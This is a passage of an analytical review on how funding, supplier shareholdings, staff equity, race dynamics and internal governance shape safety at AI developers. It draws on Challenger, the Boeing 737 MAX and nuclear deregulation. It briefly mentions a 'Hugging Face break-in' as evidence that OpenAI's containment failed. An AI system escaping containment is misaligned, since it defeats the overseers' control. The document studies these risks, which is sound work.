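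OpenAI's computing figure is of similar size, but it describes plans, which a company can cut more easily than a signed contract. The company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation. That presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in, which was less than it had projected earlier. The shortfall has to be covered by savings, investors or lenders. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on its next fundraising. If a shortage of cash does shorten testing, researchers would have more reason to look for that effect at OpenAI.

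### Suppliers who own shares

Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Five of them sell chips or computing to Anthropic, directly or through partners. The sale followed a May funding round in which, according to Anthropic, cloud companies supplied $15 billion and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested.

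Suppliers provided about 22% of the money Anthropic received in November. They provided nearly three-quarters of the total announced in OpenAI's February round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. The remaining $30 billion came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group.

A chip supplier that owns shares in a developer has an additional reason to favour growth, because it profits when the developer buys more chips as well as when the developer becomes more valuable. It could lose sales if the developer found a cheaper way to train a model, which an ordinary shareholder might welcome. The supplier may also have a reason for caution that other shareholders lack, since a company that sells chips to every developer would suffer badly if one developer's accident led governments to restrict training everywhere.

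Conditions on funding could put more direct pressure on a release date. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, while some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. Suppose a developer must sell $20 billion in a quarter to unlock $10 billion of funding, and expects to sell $21 billion if it releases a model on time but $19 billion if it waits. Waiting would cost it both $2 billion in sales and access to the $10 billion.

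The November sale weakened this pressure. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares counted towards the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from the company under certain conditions. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid $2.5 billion of that at once. Anthropic turned about $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash that it could keep even if it missed a milestone.

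Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, solely to cover the rent on equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Anthropic never receives the loan as cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during a period of breach, and compounds quarterly. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher. A loan like this makes a delay easier to afford this year but harder once repayment is due.

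The suppliers' new shares carry no vote on general matters, and control stays with the founders and the trust. The suppliers' contracts may give them more influence than their shares do, because the contracts set out when money becomes available and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner rightly adds that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

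### Staff paid in shares

Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, so the people who test a model have a financial interest in its release. An engineer with $5 million of shares loses $100,000 if news of a delay lowers the price by 2%. That loss is immediate and certain, whereas the accident that the delay might prevent will probably never happen.

The same engineer also has an unusually strong reason to fear an accident that would ruin the company, because their savings and salary both depend on it, while an outside investor may own shares in a hundred companies. The strength of that reason depends largely on when the engineer can sell. Someone free to sell next month can profit from a popular release before its faults come to light, but someone who has to hold the shares for five years remains exposed to those faults.

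Stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, make risk more attractive. If that price is $83 and the share rises to $120, the holder gains $37. If the share is below $83 when the option expires, the option is worthless, whether the share has fallen to $60 or to nothing. Once a fall looks likely, the holder would therefore lose little more from a catastrophe than from an ordinary setback.

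Shares can also affect whether staff speak up, because people who would forfeit valuable shares by resigning may stay silent, or stay on and object from inside. Anthropic has an unusual class of employee stock that holders lose if they join a competitor. Anthropic says these shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so an employee who forfeits them loses some influence but no money.

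### Money that makes delay affordable

Finance can also favour safety. Suppose a new model is worth $100 billion to its developer, and three more months of testing would remove a 2% chance of an accident that destroys this value. The testing is worth $2 billion to the owners, even if they ignore everyone else's losses. Patient owners who want a return of 4% a year lose about $1 billion by waiting three months for the $100 billion, while owners who want 20% lose about $4.5 billion. Given the same test results, only the patient owners would delay the release.

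Ample cash allows a developer to be patient, but the developer can also spend it on training a larger model sooner. Anthropic intends to use the proceeds of its share sale for general corporate purposes, including computing, and investors presumably bought the shares hoping for growth. A researcher who found that richer developers test for longer would still need to check whether they also build dangerous models faster.

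Competition gives owners more to lose by waiting. If a rival would take the market during those three months, the owners risk losing a large part of the $100 billion, so even an owner with no interest in quick returns might refuse to wait.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment of this problem. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

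A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values the other team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the other one winning. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth s − d to it. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays only if

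s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race. It chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result, where Δ is the lead.

With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it. If enmity (e) falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

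Armstrong and colleagues then average over possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. For two teams, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(3e) when μ is no greater than enmity, e. This gives 67% when both are 0.5. Halving enmity to 0.25 lowers the chance to 42%, calculated with a slightly longer formula that applies when μ is greater than e. The improvement is smaller than in the single example because the two teams are often so close that the leader still skimps on safety.

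The risk also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capability. With μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both. The accounts a developer must publish when it sells shares to the public show its sales and spending but reveal little about how good an unreleased model is, so a share sale may do little to move the risk from 78% towards 67%. At some other values of μ and e, sharing information about capability makes the race more dangerous.

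This model does not include money, so financing can affect risk only through the size of the lead (d) or the level of enmity (e). Funding the leader widens its lead and lets it be safer. Funding the follower narrows the lead and raises the risk. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

### Investors with stakes in both teams

Several investors now own parts of rival developers. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the share sale, not counting the extra shares sold through the underwriters, and has committed $50 billion to OpenAI. Nvidia has invested in both. Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation, has also bought Anthropic shares. An investor who owns part of both teams should care less which one wins, which could lower e.

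Armstrong and colleagues did not include investors in their model, so applying it to them is an interpretation. Suppose an investor owns a share x of the follower and a smaller share y of the leader, and winning would be worth the same to either company. The investor then values the leader's success at y/x of the follower's, so the investor's enmity towards the leader is 1 − y/x. An investor with 10% of the follower and 5% of the leader has an enmity of 0.5. Raising the stake in the leader to 7.5% lowers it to 0.25. In the example with a lead of 0.2, if the follower acted on this investor's wishes, the extra 2.5 percentage points would reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

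Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the follower decides whether to overtake. Amazon's $50 billion would buy roughly 6% of OpenAI at the price of the February round. If Anthropic were behind, Amazon's enmity would be about 0.59. If OpenAI were behind, Amazon would make more money if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did, so it would have no financial reason to want OpenAI to catch up. Google owns all of Google DeepMind and 13.4% of Anthropic, so if DeepMind were behind Anthropic, Google's enmity would still be about 0.87.

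These shareholdings probably make little difference in practice. Amazon doesn't choose Anthropic's safety level, and its Anthropic shares carry no general vote. The managers and engineers who do choose it mostly have their careers, and often their savings, in one company. An investor's money also helps the follower catch up. If a new stake lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 but the investment cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio of lead to enmity (d/e) would remain 0.4 and the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

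An investor that tried to persuade both companies to slow down could also run into competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines direct cooperation between developers, such as joint testing, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. An American regulator might see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, or object to rivals exchanging sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage developers from cooperating. Felstead cites the race model to support the view that cooperation reduces hostility and therefore danger. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects could reduce enmity, but their equations take the level of enmity as given and show only that a lower level makes the race safer.

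### Customers who pay for safety

Competition looks less harmful in the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026). In the race model, one team wins a single prize, whereas Tsoy's model has one developer, which earns money by charging for access to its AI. Its customers are businesses that compete with one another, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the developer pays nothing directly.

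The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee, adds safety training of its own if it wishes, and finally decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, N is the amount of useful safety training and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. The agency's own examples count fully towards N. The developer's count for less because they are more general, but every agency benefits from them.

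Accidents cost the agencies money, so the developer can charge them a higher fee for a safer model. This gives it a commercial reason to invest in safety even though no one can sue it. But because the fee is negotiated, the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose further training would cost $70 million and save the agencies $100 million. If the developer can recover only half of that saving in fees, it would spend $70 million to earn $50 million, so it won't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates with the developer separately.

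Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more cheaply and take business from its rivals. Because part of its gain is its rivals' loss, each agency invests more in safety training than would be best for the industry's total profit. Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), accident costs fall in proportion to training, and the agencies do some training of their own. By Tsoy's formulas, safety training is then about 53% above the level that maximises the industry's profit, compared with about 15% above when there are two agencies.

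Adding competitors can also make the product less safe, because it reduces each agency's profit and with it the benefit of cutting costs on every sale. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces total safety training by about 17%. With enough customers, the developer's own training becomes the larger influence, and total safety rises again as customers are added, because a single improvement benefits all of them.

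In an extension, Tsoy considers several rival developers. Competition lowers the fees they can charge but doesn't change the amount of safety training, as long as customers can't switch too easily. In the race model, by contrast, the presence of a close rival causes the danger. The results differ because safety training in Tsoy's model costs money but doesn't delay the product or make it less useful, and no developer can win the whole market by finishing first.

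The way a developer charges also matters. Tsoy finds that a developer invests more in safety if customers pay a lump sum on top of the cost of running the AI than if they pay a higher price for each use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, which give the weaker incentive in Tsoy's model. The minimum payments in its newer contracts look a little more like a lump sum, so they might slightly strengthen the incentive and make Anthropic's computing bills easier to pay.

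Tsoy concludes that moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability can increase safety training, but it also makes the business less profitable. If training does little to prevent the accidents in question, the loss of profit can outweigh the stronger incentive.

The model covers identical agencies, none of which gains enough from AI to drive the others out, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The last of these limits matters most for frontier developers. A travel agency will pay to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice because its customers complain. It has little reason to pay for a safeguard against someone else using the same AI model to design a weapon, since the victims are not its customers and would probably never connect the attack with the agency. In the equation, b would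 be close to zero for such harm. If commercial incentives alone determined safety spending, one would expect developers to work carefully on errors that paying customers notice and do much less to prevent rare disasters that harm strangers. Researchers could test this by comparing how developers divide their safety budgets between the two.

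## How can an organisation let a known danger through?

A developer can have good financial reasons for caution and still release a dangerous model, even when some of its staff have noticed the danger. After many accidents in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power, investigators found that people inside the organisation had known about the hazard for years. Kroll and colleagues call it a common misconception that such disasters are freak events. Researchers disagree about why the warnings had so little effect, and a company's structure could make much difference under only some of their explanations.

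### Four accounts of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow's best-known case is Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination.

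Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations" were more hopeful. Some organisations have strong safety records even though their equipment is unreliable. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations investigate small irregularities, value maintenance as well as innovation, and give people overlapping duties so that they check one another's work. But it's hard to tell a reliable organisation from a lucky one. An organisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one.

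The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. She attributed the decision to the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept a departure from safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. In her account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. The rival explanation is that they were "amoral calculators" who knowingly traded safety for money. If sincere mistakes like the one Vaughan describes are typical, the financial incentives of owners and managers explain only part of the danger, because perhaps nobody is comparing the cost of a precaution with the cost of an accident.

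Nancy Leveson, the system-safety pioneer whose work Dobbe drew on, treats an accident as a failure of control between the levels of a system. Regulators set limits for a company, its managers set limits for engineers, and each level needs reports from the one below to know whether its limits are working. An accident can follow if a limit is missing or unenforced, or if the reports don't arrive.

These accounts lead to different research. For Perrow, the main decision is whether to build a dangerous system at all, and moving a safety team up the organisation chart would change little. Research on high-reliability organisations implies that two companies with the same technology could have very different accident records. In Leveson's approach, it matters who may waive a limit and who hears about it. Vaughan also blames structure, but Barkett and colleagues conclude from this work that extra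 rules are unlikely to be enough, since people can drift towards disaster while following existing rules.

### Challenger, from the first test to the last night

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. A layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, which could loosen the backup ring. The design calculations had predicted that the joint would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos of protest, which a superior signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either.

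On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 53 thousandths of an inch into a primary ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so the programme needed a waiver. It got one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, recalled that people in the programme had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers still assumed that the backup ring would nearly always work.

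In February 1984 two primary rings eroded on one flight, and Thiokol's engineers gave NASA a limit for acceptable damage. They had calculated that gas could eat away at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 95 thousandths missing still sealed. NASA relied on that margin of five thousandths to accept erosion on future flights, although the original design had allowed for no damage. Deviance becomes normal in this way, and each step at NASA came with an engineering argument that a reasonable person could accept.

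A safety check on the seals was making the damage more frequent. Technicians forced air into the joint, and higher pressure made the test more reliable but blew holes in the putty. After they raised the pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and after a second increase it reached 88%. A precaution that worsens the hazard fits Perrow's theory, except that this interaction didn't surprise the engineers. Both Thiokol and NASA knew about it and kept the higher pressure.

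The flight of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past a primary ring. Thiokol told NASA that cold made this more likely, and judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". In its laboratory tests later that year, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F as a gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

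In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 171 thousandths of an inch, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. He could also waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row. The justification was that a weak leak test had missed one bad ring, and later joints had passed a stronger test. The Commission found that the officials two levels up, who approved launches, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

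On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall overnight to the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −5°C. Thiokol's engineers arranged a teleconference and advised against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled" by the recommendation, but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had already flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that a limit of 53°F might mean waiting until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of its engineers, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, then asked Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the teleconference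 resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later explained the change of mind to the Commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". At earlier reviews Thiokol had needed to prove that it was ready. The reversal mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. In the Commission's list of flights from February 1984 on, when the higher test pressure was in use, all four with rings below 65°F came back with erosion. But eight of the eleven warmer flights also had rings with erosion or signs of heat or soot. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

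Mulloy's 24 successful flights were weak evidence too. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe ones would still happen 38% of the time.

The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Later that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships, but didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled. The next morning the rings were at about 31°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died. The Commission concluded that the seals in a joint of the right booster had failed.

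Vaughan's theory explains the years of growing tolerance well, but Leveson's explains the last months better, because a limit existed, the manager who imposed it could also waive it, and the news did not reach the people with authority over the launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those people would have launched if they had known all the facts, although that is easy for officials to say after a disaster.

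Money had a less obvious influence. NASA had chosen Thiokol mainly for its low costs, and the contract was worth an estimated $800 million. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that Thiokol might lose the work to a competitor if it did not fix the rings, so the fear of losing business was then a reason to deal with the danger. Six months later, the same dependence on NASA was a reason not to disappoint it. Boisjoly believed that management was under great pressure to launch, but Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference.

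### Boeing and delegated oversight

NASA was both its contractor's customer and its contractor's overseer. Boeing had an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, when it developed the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees acting on the regulator's behalf did much of the safety analysis. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

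Barkett and colleagues report that a congressional investigation found that the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers. They think decades of mostly successful collaboration had led the regulator to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. Boeing also argued that the system had worked in a military tanker, even though, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways.

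The Boeing case is an awkward example of innocent drift. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led the company to suppress safety activities, and Barkett and colleagues themselves write that its engineers knew the risks and that its culture overrode their concerns. This is closer to the amoral calculator than to Vaughan's sincere managers. The distinction affects the remedy, because the threat of punishment may deter someone who knowingly cuts corners but has less effect on someone who believes the product is safe.

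### Four mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers, as organisations, are prone to the same kind of drift. They take four mechanisms from earlier research and look for each in the AI industry. A review they cite found similar dynamics in 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Their own three cases all ended in disaster, so they can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. Estimating that would also require statistics on organisations that had no accident.

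Production pressure, the pressure to deliver on schedule, makes safety work look like delay. Barkett and colleagues see it in the competition between a few developers and between the United States and China, and they believe that people urging caution at AI developers already carry the burden of proof. They support this by citing the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, Felstead's paper on cooperation, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a paper on the rhetoric of AI races, but none of these is a study of actual release meetings. Establishing the claim would take something like the testimony of the people on the call before the Challenger launch.

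False assurance from past success means taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and nothing bad happens after release, the developer may become more confident in both the model and the tests. This inference is worse for AI than it was for the shuttle. The shuttle flew repeatedly with much the same design, but a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not. Barkett and colleagues treat the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that the danger is real. The break-in proves that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that earlier successes had made anyone careless.

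Structural secrecy is the loss of information through ordinary division of labour, even when nobody hides anything. Safety staff, product staff and executives have different information and incentives, and the people who attack a model to find its faults may have no authority to stop its release. The best evidence is the public statements of people who resigned from OpenAI, among them Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. They knew the company directly, but people who resign in protest are not representative of its staff.

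The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, much as Boeing's employees certified its aircraft. Expertise also accumulates inside the companies, making them harder for outsiders to check. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, since the same paper describes AI governance as embryonic, which suggests there was little oversight to erode.

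Normalisation raises a similar problem, because people can only depart from a norm that exists. NASA's norm was a design in which gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings. AI has few settled standards, so whatever the industry does tends to become the standard. To detect drift, a researcher would need a fixed commitment to compare against, such as an early version of a developer's safety framework.

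Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Normalisation can be fully demonstrated only after the failure it predicts. Until then, resignations and revised policies are also consistent with an organisation that is learning under difficult conditions, though the direction and timing of the revisions might help to tell the two apart. It is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning at all, whereas an engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

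Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall understood the danger to Challenger and repeatedly wrote it down, but the officials who approved the launch had not heard about the latest problems. Awareness in one part of an organisation is therefore not enough. AI companies differ in that their leaders talk about catastrophic risk in public, but those leaders may not have heard about a particular fault in a particular model.

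### Remedies inside the company

Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, warn against treating safety culture as a component to install. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noticed that engineers talk about culture as though it were an operating system. Culture affects whether a junior employee feels able to object, but it doesn't make anyone act on the objection. Experiments with devil's advocates, people assigned to disagree, have found limited effects when the dissent is not genuine. Kroll and colleagues think the organisation has to agree in advance that certain objections will be decisive, instead of arguing each time about whether they should be.

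Several proposals are meant to give objections that kind of force. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model common in banking. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who also manage its risks. The second, such as a risk or compliance department, helps and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. At an AI developer, a research lead would belong to the first line, and an auditor in the third would check whether the other two were doing what they claimed.

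In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three lines model said their organisation used it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that the second line often sees only what the first chooses to show it, and that when several people share responsibility, none of them takes it. Kroll and colleagues describe another weakness at Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test and found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

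Internal audit has somewhat better support. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats part-time directors' dependence on executives for information as the central problem. The head of audit tells the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to the board on the size of the risks. An auditor at NASA, for example, might have told the officials responsible for launches that a manager had waived the same constraint six times.

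The evidence on internal audit comes from other industries and rarely measures harm. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same companies. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but this does not show that those units had fewer accidents. Other studies link internal audit to stronger financial controls and less fraud. Schuett adds that audit causes delay, that executives often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. When Schuett was writing, no leading AI developer appeared to have its own internal audit function, although big technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did.

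*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what auditors could examine. Auditing a model gives the most direct view of its dangers, but the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways to misuse it. Auditing the company's governance, including who can override a decision and how, costs less and stays valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on developers yet covered governance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets each company decide who does the work.

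An ethics board reviews a company's conduct and is separate from its board of directors. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that such a board could review model releases, advise the directors or receive complaints from whistleblowers. An internal board gets information more easily, but executives can dissolve it. An external board can make binding decisions if the company agrees by contract to follow them, though the company could still break the contract and accept the penalty.

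Ethics boards have a discouraging record. Google closed its external council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced Taser-carrying drones for schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and those powers cover what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models. The failures show that a company can ignore an advisory board, but there are too few cases to tell whether a stronger one would reduce risk.

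*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes shielding safety units from the chief executive, using independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve as a model. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, can be dismissed only for good cause and don't depend on Congress for funds. Caputo's example in AI is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive appoints its members, so the board has to check the chief executive using information from the chief executive's own appointees. Caputo would have the board approve appointments, protect members from dismissal and fund the unit with money that does not depend on the company's growth.

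The proposal addresses a weakness that Challenger exposed, since the Thiokol executives who reversed their engineers' advice worked for a company that needed NASA's business. But Caputo argues by analogy and reports no test of the idea in a company. Protecting individual members from dismissal also would not stop an executive from dissolving their whole unit, which OpenAI denies doing to its preparedness team. If the company funded the unit with its own shares, the safety staff would again have a financial interest in the next release.

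## What do other hazardous industries show about ownership, money and accidents?

Inquiries like the one into Challenger explain how an organisation failed to stop a danger, but they can't show whether one kind of owner has more accidents than another. To find out, economists have compared large numbers of power plants, airlines, factories and nursing homes. They chose industries where harm is common enough to count and where someone is required to record it. Their results conflict. Nuclear plants in the United States seem to have become no more dangerous, and perhaps safer, after utilities sold them to companies whose income depended on market prices, but nursing homes became deadlier for many patients after private investors bought them.

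### Nuclear plants before and after a sale

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every American power reactor. State regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's running costs and give it a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive plant in its place, and the regulator let it charge customers for the difference. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

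Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied how the sales affected the amount of electricity the reactors produced. They used a difference-in-differences method, as does the main study of safety. This method takes the change at the sold reactors and subtracts the change at the unsold ones over the same period. Comparing the two groups only after the sales could mislead, because they may always have differed. Comparing only the sold reactors before and after could also mislead, because the whole industry was improving. The average reactor produced 61% of its designed output in the 1970s and 92% in the 2000s.

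Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at reactors that were sold, and from 0.8 to 0.6 at the others. The fall was 0.4 at the sold reactors and 0.2 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is a fall of 0.2. Comparing the groups only in the later period would show no difference, and looking only at the sold reactors would mean attributing the whole fall of 0.4 to the sale.

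Davis and Wolfram did this for every reactor i in every month t with the equation

Y_it = β₀ + β₁D_it + β₂X_it + δ_i + ω_t + ε_it.

Y is the reactor's output as a percentage of its designed capacity. D is 0 before a sale and 1 afterwards, so β₁ is the effect of the sale. Each reactor has its own constant, δ, which accounts for features that never change, such as its design and location. Each month has a constant, ω, which accounts for anything that affects all reactors at once, such as a new federal rule. X is the reactor's age, and ε is the variation left unexplained. With only the monthly constants, a sale appeared to raise output by 6.5 percentage points. Adding the reactor constants raised the estimate to 10.4 points, because the sold reactors had performed worse than the others before they were sold.

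The method assumes that, without a sale, the sold reactors would have improved as much as the others did. Nobody can observe that, but Davis and Wolfram checked the most likely ways this assumption could fail. One is that buyers might have picked reactors that were about to improve. State policy largely decided which reactors changed hands, though, because utilities sold their nuclear plants in all but one of the states where regulators pushed for such sales. Another is that ten reactors, seven of them later sold, had been out of service for a year or more between 1996 and 1998 and might have recovered under any owner. Leaving them out made little difference to the results.

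Even so, the design isolates the combined effect of a sale, in which a reactor got a new owner and lost its guaranteed prices at the same time. One older case suggests that the prices mattered a good deal. From 1988, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed rate for each unit of electricity, and output rose substantially under the same owner.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, applied the design to safety and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman thinks this is because a safety failure can shut a plant down, which is very expensive for an owner without guaranteed prices. By Davis and Wolfram's figures, a typical plant with two reactors sells about $120,000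 of electricity an hour, so a 30-day shutdown would cost it $86 million in sales, most of it profit. The new owners cut costs elsewhere. At the six sold plants with usable records, employment fell by 18%, compared with about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept.

The improvement in safety is less certain than the rise in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Davis and Wolfram also found fewer automatic shutdowns after a sale, but chance could explain the result (p = 0.09). Their data did rule out an increase of more than 5%. The sales probably did not make emergency shutdowns more common, but it is much less certain that they made them rarer.

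### Airline profits and accidents

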